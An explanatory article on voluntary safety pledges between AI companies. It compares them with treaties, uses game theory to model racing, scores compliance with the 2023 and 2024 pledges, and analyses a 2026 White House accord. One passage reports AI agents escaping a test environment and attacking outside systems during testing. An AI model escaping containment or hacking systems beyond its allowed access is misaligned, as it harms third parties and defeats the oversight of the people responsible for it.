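# Safety agreements between AI companies, and how they compare with treaties between states

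## What these agreements are and why a company would want one

Safety agreements between AI companies are promises about how the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models will build, test and release them. The leading companies, often called labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They have promised each other, governments and the public that they will look for dangerous abilities in their models, share warnings and allow outside review, and some have discussed slowing down together. Many of these promises cannot be enforced in court. States that want to limit each other's weapons face a similar problem, and they usually use treaties.

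Interest in such agreements rose sharply in 2026, but people who want restraint disagree about who should organise it. In June OpenAI said that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). In September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote a letter calling on the companies themselves to work together on pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities (New York State Assembly, 2026).

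### Five kinds of promise

A company writes its own safety policy and can change it without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic, for example, updated its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. A pledge is a public promise that creates no legal duty on its own. The signatories of the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, for instance, committed to avoiding an arms race. A conditional promise takes effect only if particular others do the same. Anthropic made one in June 2026, when it said it expected to slow down or pause if the means of checking existed and other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* reproduces the passage.

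A contract between companies creates duties that one of them can enforce against another in court. Public examples on AI safety are scarce, and the nearest is the information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025. The Forum is an industry non-profit whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes the agreement as voluntary and notes that very few details are public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a court would enforce any part of it.

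A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for treaties. A treaty binds a state because the state has consented to it, often by ratification, a formal act that establishes its consent internationally. The state must then perform the treaty in good faith. Lawyers call this rule *pacta sunt servanda*, "agreements must be kept", and the Convention's preamble describes it as universally recognized. No world police force enforces it, and international courts generally need the consent of the states that appear before them. A state that breaks a treaty mostly faces the reactions of other states, which may protest, retaliate, or refuse to deal with it next time. A company that breaks a pledge faces similar reactions from its customers, staff, rivals and regulators. Treaties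 and company promises therefore differ only in degree, and a company's promise can even be easier to enforce if it is a contract, because a national court can make the company pay.

### Why a careful company may still race

The standard account of the problem comes from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time. They start from the idea that firms ordinarily make safe products because customers pay more for them, courts award damages against unsafe ones, and regulators set minimum standards. They think these incentives are all weaker for AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and its makers can barely measure it. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product, and the damages from a large enough disaster would exceed anything the company could pay.

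Competition makes matters worse. If being first brings the largest reward, a company can improve its expected place in the race by spending less on safety tests. This worsens its rivals' expected places, which gives them a reason to cut their spending too. In the extreme case, they all keep cutting until winning is barely worthwhile. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they have not raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the minimum level of safety to one that most people accept.

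AI companies' staff now describe their position in similar terms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that the signatories of the July statement said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one company from easing off alone. By September, executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint across the field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

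A small table shows the trap. Companies A and B each choose to be careful or to race. The numbers are invented, and a higher number is better for the company that receives it.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 points by being careful and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B can reason in the same way, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to be careful does not change the temptation to race, and trust increases it. If A believes that B will be careful with probability *p*, A gets 1 + *p* more points on average by racing than by being careful, so the temptation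 is greatest when A trusts B completely.

The answer can change when the companies deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose A cheats once and B responds by racing in every later round. A gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each round after that, whereas it would have got 3 in every round by staying honest. After two rounds A has 6 either way, but after three it has 7 instead of 9. The threat of B's response deters A only if A cares enough about later rounds and B is likely enough to notice the cheating. The companies must also not know which round is the last. If they did, both would race in it, so neither would have a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round. Askell and colleagues therefore think single-round tables are more likely to make people too pessimistic than too optimistic.

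Limited experimental evidence suggests that people in a race respond to each other's moves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had paired participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe move advanced a player by 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Participants played no less unsafely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. But in an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people chose the unsafe move more often when their opponent had just done so. They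 also seemed to choose it more often when they were behind, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. These findings need to be replicated, and the players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could affect everyone.

### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that strengthen a company's reason to be careful. They are easiest to see once cheating is less rewarding. Suppose a fine or a loss of customers takes 3 points from a company whenever it races alone, so that the 5 in the table becomes 2. A now does best by matching B. If B is careful, A gets 3 for being careful and 2 for racing. If B races, A gets 0 for being careful and 1 for racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. A's choice now depends on how much it trusts B. Care is better for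 A when 3*p* is greater than 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or when A is more than 50% confident that B will be careful. The table below applies the five conditions to this example, changing one number at a time.

| Condition | Meaning | Change in the example | Confidence A needs in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company is more confident that the other will be careful | None: the confidence itself rises | 1/2 |
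| Shared upside | Both gain more if both are careful | 3 becomes 4 | 1/3 |
| Low exposure | A careful company loses less if the other races | 0 becomes 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Low advantage | A company gains less by racing alone | 2 becomes 1 | 1/3 |
| Shared downside | Both do worse if both race | 1 becomes 0.5 | 1/3 |

The conditions reinforce one another. When a company sees that its rival has less to gain from cheating, it has more reason to trust the rival, which may trust it in return. Distrust can build in the same way. In their 2019 paper, Askell and colleagues therefore recommend correcting false beliefs about rivals' intentions, doing safety research jointly, opening more of the work to outside scrutiny, and rewarding high standards. They prefer to increase openness in small steps, so that there is little to gain by cheating at any one step. In a plain-language summary of the argument, OpenAI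 gives a modest example of shared upside, a series of events called Risk Salon where fraud and compliance staff from different companies compare notes.

### Whether the real payoffs look like this

Coming first may be worth less than the table implies, because later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues concede that these advantages may outweigh a head start, and they present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases.

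Two other doubts make the outlook worse. One is that a company may believe it would be the safest leader. Losing would then mean living with a reckless rival's system as well as giving up the market, so its score of 0 for losing might fall to −2. In the stag-hunt example, this raises the confidence A needs from one half to three quarters. A company might even release a system it thought worse than no system at all, because it feared the rival's more. OpenAI's Charter offers one way out. It commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to artificial general intelligence first. But OpenAI would have to recognise the rival as safety-conscious, and a company convinced that it is the safest leader will not readily do that.

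The other doubt is that a single advance could put one company years ahead, leaving the loser no later round in which to retaliate. In 2019 Askell and colleagues called the case for a definite finishing line speculative and said the race might never end, though they granted that very rapid progress would make it more like a single round. That concession matters more now because Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the June 2026 essay behind the conditional promise, reports that AI is already speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic adds that a system able to design its own successor is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

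Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, worked out how the answer depends on the danger. In their model two profit-seeking firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety knowledge advances at a steady, slower rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms run a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a share of top development speed, α the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. The model boils the danger of racing down to a single number, the effective hazard:

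- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is stable, in the sense that neither firm gains by changing course alone, and lasting restraint is not.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

With *g* = 1/2, α = 2 and β = 1, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing. But if a firm slightly ahead slows for a while against a rival that never slows, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep a profit-seeking firm racing.

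An agreement helps most in the middle band, where each firm would slow down if it expected the other to. In the lowest band, slowing down is against both firms' interests, so somebody would have to change the payoffs before a promise could work. There is no agreed estimate of the hazard, so we can't say which band the real companies are in. The model also treats a disaster only as lost profit, so a company that cared about the harm to everyone else would slow down more readily than these cut-offs suggest.

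Different safety questions may well correspond to different games in game theory. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic dilemmas for testing AI models, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, and brinkmanship to chicken, in which disaster follows if neither side gives way. If these matches are right, companies should find it easier to agree on sharing warnings than on slowing down.

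### Four questions to ask of any agreement

*Whom does it bind?* A single company racing outside the agreement can leave every careful company with the 0 in the table. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to agree.

The parties promise to take care over safety, but a company can take more or less care, and it can fall short without meaning to. Askell and colleagues point out that if the wording is vague, there may be no clear line between keeping an agreement and breaking it, so the other companies may have nothing definite to respond to.

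Fudenberg and Koh find that, in the middle band of their model, pacing can survive only if rivals learn of each other's progress soon enough. A company that hides its internal models until release can build a lead before anyone reacts and keep much of it afterwards. To shorten the delay in noticing a breach, they suggest embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers with ongoing access much like an employee's.

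Breaching a safety agreement could lead to a fine, a lawsuit, a damaged reputation or a rival's decision to start racing again. A company tempted to cheat would weigh these consequences, adjusted for the chance of getting caught, against what it would gain.

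## The pledges of 2023 and 2024, and how far companies kept them

AI companies made their first large set of shared safety promises in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second round that September, with Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made another set of promises to the British and South Korean governments. Both sets are pledges without legal force. Enough time has passed for outsiders to have checked what the companies did about them.

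### What the companies promised the White House

The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is about three pages long. The companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, and to work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four promises, which concerned public trust, were to mark AI-generated sound and images, report what models can and cannot do, research harms to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

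Some of the pledges are specific, such as the one requiring a company to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. The report must cover the company's safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Other pledges are so loose that almost any company could claim to have kept them. For example, the signatories "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams and to protecting children.

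The promises about particular models were also narrow. For the July signatories, they covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, they did not require a company to report on a new model that only matched these. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that for the September signatories the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. It did not adapt the promises to different kinds of company, so firms that hardly develop models still promised to protect model weights.

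Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their promises. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that some of the promises called for outside oversight but didn't specify who would audit the systems or hold the companies to account. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, found nothing in the announcement about open-sourcing models or how to decide whether to release one. The commentary left open whether the promises would become a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it. The administration called the promises a first step towards binding rules.

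### Scoring the 2023 promises

To find out what the companies had done, Wang and colleagues turned the White House text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a verbatim excerpt, with two to seven for each promise. One indicator is whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and another is whether it offers bounties for reporting weaknesses. The researchers scored all 16 companies on all 30 indicators, using only what each company had published by 31 December 2024. A company got a 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and a 0 otherwise.

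Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations for whether the company had shown that it kept its promise. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the promises' ambiguous wording. That ambiguity would also make it hard for a rival to judge whether a company had kept its promise when deciding whether to retaliate.

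The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3%.

The seven July signatories averaged 69.0% and the eight September signatories 44.6%. Signing early may have mattered less than this gap suggests, because one of the July seven, Inflection, scored only 36.7%, below the September average. The other six averaged 74.4% and were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time. Membership may have helped, since the Forum has published guidance meant partly to help companies keep such promises. But these six are also large or well-funded developers with more safety work to report, and it isn't possible to separate the two effects using the scores alone.

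Scores also varied widely from promise to promise.

| Promise | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Companies that make neither passed automatically; the eight that do averaged about 84% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research harms to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
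| Share information | 53% | All 16 had joined a suitable forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with government |
| Red-team models | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
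| Protect model weights | 23% | No more than six companies scored anything |

Wang and colleagues give the average score for securing model weights as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The gap equals the effect of scoring Palantir at 100% instead of 0%, and weight security has the lowest average either way. The promise on marking content has the highest score and makes the companies' overall record look better. Without it, the average across the remaining indicators drops from 53% to about 47%.

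These figures measure what companies disclosed, which is not always what they did. Only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could protect its weights well, keep the details private, and still score zero for it. The method also raises some scores, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did something counterproductive. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

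Meta claimed to have kept the promise on sharing information by publishing material about its models, and Salesforce claimed credit for a bug bounty programme without specifying that it covered AI systems. Wang and colleagues accepted neither claim. They prefer Anthropic's web page, which lists each promise beside the steps taken to meet it, and they recommend that future pledges require every signatory to report this way.

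### What the companies promised in Seoul

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had still not given this access by late April 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit.

Nine of the 16 companies at Seoul had already made the White House commitments. The newcomers extended the group beyond North America and included Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which the companies reaffirmed the White House list almost item by item and added a more concrete promise that each would publish a safety framework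 before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk from a model, describe how the company would keep risks below them, and explain what the company would do if it could not. In the extreme, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The 2024 pledge to publish a safety framework was easier to check than the 2023 list, because anyone could see whether a company had published the document on time. The contents were harder to judge. Each company chose its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". The pledge required that it be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, but it did not assign anyone to do so. Companies had only to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public helped assess their risks and their adherence to the framework.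 They could also withhold information that was commercially sensitive or would increase risk, if the harm from disclosure was disproportionate to the benefit.

### Who published a framework, and what was in it

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the 16 original signatories nine days after the deadline of 10 February 2025. It concluded that ten of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the best grade, a B−.

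A simpler measure is whether a company has published a framework for severe risks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a running list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which includes 12 companies that have. Twenty companies had signed by then, because 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia had joined the original 16. Six signatories had published no such framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The list also leaves out IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. By this measure, ten of the original 16 had delivered. An earlier version of the list, from the months after the deadline, included 11 companies, and xAI's document was still a draft.

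Some published frameworks left out part of what the companies had promised. The Seoul text had asked for procedures covering both development and deployment. Of the 12 frameworks in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development. Only six have both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's has neither.

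Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the same 12 documents in more detail. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit, and scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Several researchers reviewed the scores. The median total was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%, though SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A framework that combined the best provision from any company on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could have promised much more by copying provisions from one another.

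An 18% score does not mean that companies kept 18% of their promises, because they had never agreed to meet the standards of the nuclear industry. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. They also scored only the documents, so a company with careful staff and a thin framework would do badly. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept in terms that an outsider could verify, and this result bears directly on the Seoul pledges. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without attaching a measurable condition. Most also left pausing to the company's discretion, allowing it to "consider" a pause or to act "as appropriate".

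### Late, missing and weakened

In the best-known case of late reporting, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in spring 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and safety tests. It published the card later. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told Fortune that Google had promised such reports to the Biden administration in 2023 and again under a G7 code of conduct (*Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card*, 2025). In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of violating its safety commitments (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, 2025). Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

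The wording gave Google room to say it had kept its pledges. The White House text requires a report for each significant release within scope, and the Seoul text asks for public transparency, but neither sets a date. A court would have struggled to find a breach of that wording. The lawmakers have the stronger case on the promise's purpose, since a safety report that arrives after release cannot inform the decision to release.

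xAI, Elon Musk's company, had less room. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its own framework promised to share evaluation results. The February draft of that framework had also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded them on tests of hacking ability. When xAI published the final version in August, those thresholds had gone. So had a commitment to have outside red teams test its safeguards, and "would" had become "may" in several places.

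Stelling and colleagues found similar changes between the second and third versions of Google DeepMind's framework. The second version gave a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration, while the third gives no number. The third version also replaces three named oversight councils with an "appropriate governance function". When deciding whether to deploy a model, the company may now consider how much risk it adds relative to competitors' models. Changes to a framework don't prove that either company became less careful in practice. But the Seoul signatories had agreed to explain publicly any change in their approach, and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes.

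In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause regardless of what other companies did. It explained why, as the Seoul commitments required. It is less clear that the change fits the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot control, because that promise has no exception for what rivals do.

Several companies had written such exceptions into their frameworks earlier. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophic scenario possible, so Meta's model could fall below the threshold if a rival had an equally dangerous one. The previous version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had already created the danger, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. These clauses protect a careful company from falling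 behind a reckless one, but they also allow the others to lower their standards once one company does, which starts the race described by the prisoner's dilemma.

### Did companies keep only the promises that suited them?

The pattern of compliance suggests that companies mostly did what they wanted to do anyway. All 16 White House signatories published what their models can do, which also serves as advertising, but only five published safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues attribute the first result to market forces. Both groups of signatories had had more than 15 months to produce evidence, so they also suspect that the July group scored higher because the promises were closer to its existing business practices.

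Two of the lowest scores fit this explanation less well. Model weights are among an AI company's most valuable assets, so self-interest alone should make it protect them, yet companies scored worst on that promise. This is weak counter-evidence, because a company also has good reason not to describe its security. The low score on bounties is harder to dismiss. A bounty works only if outsiders know about it, so a company that offers one will want to advertise it, yet half the companies scored zero. Perhaps they were less willing to have outsiders look for faults than the promise implied. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that company policies discourage outside testers, who may fear legal action.

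Stelling and colleagues scored the Seoul frameworks on 65 criteria. On 16 of these, the best score came from outside the five companies they list as leading developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Smaller companies may have had good ideas, or they may have found it easy to use ambitious language because nobody was pressing them to act on it. Neither study compares the signatories with similar companies that promised nothing, so we don't know how much either set of pledges changed what companies did.

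The better case for the pledges is that later rules adopted the norms they set. METR proposed frontier safety policies in 2023, and the first company tried one that September. METR's first comparison of these policies, in August 2024, covered three. After the Seoul deadline there were 11, and then 12. California now requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for one. In a little over two years, one company's voluntary pilot became an international pledge and then a legal duty. This supports GovAI's "building block" view, at least outside US federal policy. It does not show that the laws depended on the pledges, since the European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021, before any of these companies had made such pledges.

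### After the change of administration

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI. According to Wang and colleagues, nobody undid the companies' separate commitments to the White House. However, little was left to hold the companies to them. The Biden administration had said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, and there was no other arrangement for monitoring. The commitments were also meant to last only until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The text does not specify whose regulations, so a company could now argue that Californian or European law has ended them.

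The Seoul commitments depended less on Washington, because Britain and South Korea had organised them. The UK government's official page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists further signatories added on 7 February 2025, less than three weeks after the inauguration. Companies continued to publish new and revised frameworks through that year. The White House took up company promises again with its accord of September 2026.

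## The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" here means AI, because Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use it in place of the older term. The accord is voluntary and one page long, compared with about three pages for the 2023 commitments. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of its board in charge of the results. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration agreed on the first ones.

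### How the accord came about

In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* Anthropic later reported that its own models had reached other organisations' systems during tests. Congressional elections were due on 3 November, and in one poll more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI. Eastland (2026) recalled in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump had earlier dismissed doomsday fears about AI as "a hoax".

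Meta, one of the companies that signed, wrote the first draft. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who had sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president the week before. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the companies signed. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that Huang gathered support among the guests, and that two of Politico's sources credited Huang and administration officials with helping to shape the text.

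Both men had played down the danger of runaway AI, according to AP's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Other signatories had called for a slowdown earlier in September, but the accord contains no promise to slow down. A company could meet all the accord's terms and still build new models as fast as possible. But Zuckerberg will find it hard to disown terms that he drafted, and he might never have signed an accord written by the most worried companies.

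### Who signed and who did not

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was speaking at OpenAI's developer conference that day.

Nearly two dozen executives came to the lunch. Those who attended without signing included Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir had all made the 2023 commitments, as had all six of the accord's signatories except xAI.

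All six companies are American. The Seoul commitments also covered foreign developers, including a Chinese one, so the accord does less than they did to address rivals that don't sign. Trump did not want it to do more, and on the day of the signing he described AI as a race with China in which there is no second place.

Nvidia's promise also covers only the models it builds. The accord concerns companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, so it does not cover the chips Nvidia sells to almost everyone else in the industry.

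### The four layers

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the text, which Trump posted on his social network, Truth Social.

The first layer consists of controls inside the company. Staff should monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". They apply during training as well as after release. The 2023 promise to publish safety reports covered only public releases, but OpenAI's agents caused their damage during a test.

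The clause on hacking is the easiest for outsiders to test, because the owner of a hacked system may notice and complain without any help from the AI company. But the companies promised only controls meant to prevent hacking, so after an incident a company could still argue that it had kept its word.

In the second layer, each company gives an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that any faults are fixed, so the people who run a safeguard are not the only ones judging it.

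The third layer is an "independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". The choice between the two matters because an auditor typically compares a company's procedures with its records, while an evaluator tests the model. An auditor might confirm that staff had reviewed every alarm without finding out whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent.

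Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company deals with the problems they find. The clause does not define "independent", and a director who is not an employee may still depend on a founder who controls the shareholders' votes.

The accord is best read as a promise by the six companies to take the listed steps, and a recommendation that everyone else do the same. As Eastland points out, the list describes what companies "should" do, which sounds like advice. But near the end the signatories declare that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it.

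They also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that this promise could matter more than the four layers, which go little further than what the leading companies had already committed to. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had recently said they would admit embedded evaluators. Regular meetings would be new, and companies have worried that discussing safety together might break antitrust law. The accord has no legal force, so it cannot exempt companies from that law, but a company could at least point out that the president had signed a document telling it to attend.

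### What the text leaves open

Each company chooses its own auditor and decides whether to publish the findings, as Business Today's *Trump's AI push* points out. An auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, and a company that dislikes one auditor's questions can look for another. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this kind of gap a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. The question is a good one, though Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from a rule requiring accredited ones. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the financial auditors of listed companies, but the accord creates no similar body for AI auditors.

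The audit standard is just as open-ended. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the text neither names auditors nor sets out what they must test. Auditors need only check whether the controls work as intended, and the company decides what the controls are meant to do. Suppose a company plans to check one conversation in a thousand for signs that a user is building a weapon. If the auditor confirms that it does so, the control is working as intended, even though 999 of every 1,000 conversations go unchecked.

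The regular meetings could fix this if the companies agreed on a demanding common standard. Judging by Stelling and colleagues' scores, combining the best provisions of the companies' existing safety frameworks would be a start. But because they would be setting the standard they have to meet, the companies could also settle on whatever the least careful of them already does.

The auditor's report goes to the board committee. The government, the public and the other five companies have no right to see it. This weakens the accord as an agreement between companies, because a company in the stag hunt needs confidence that its rivals are complying, and an audit that only a rival's directors read does not raise that confidence. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna welcomed independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News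 International.

If an audit finds a problem, the committee should make sure the company fixes it. The text sets no deadline and does not require the company to hold back the model in the meantime. None of the four layers repeats the Seoul promise to stop, in extreme cases, if a company cannot control a model's risks.

### The dates agreed in December

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Members of the Force met the six companies on 3 December, 65 days after the signing, and that evening the White House published the dates they had agreed on. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the five commitments, which appear in the first two columns below. The other two describe how an outsider could check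 them.

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company names the team's head and explains its powers | Whether the team is new, and whether managers listen to it |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether a named auditor confirms the contract | The auditor's access, fee and findings |
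| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Whether the announcement appears and contains dates | Whether the company later keeps to it |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Whether the company publishes them or the auditor confirms them | The standards themselves, if the company keeps them private |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is keeping to the accord | Whether the company announces that the meeting took place | What the directors saw and decided |

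The roadmap is the easiest to check, because the companies promised to announce it. Checking the others requires the companies to disclose some information voluntarily. A company could meet all five deadlines and tell the public very little, as happened with several of the 2023 promises.

The last commitment is also weaker than the rest. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January. A company whose committee met in March could say it had aimed for January and missed.

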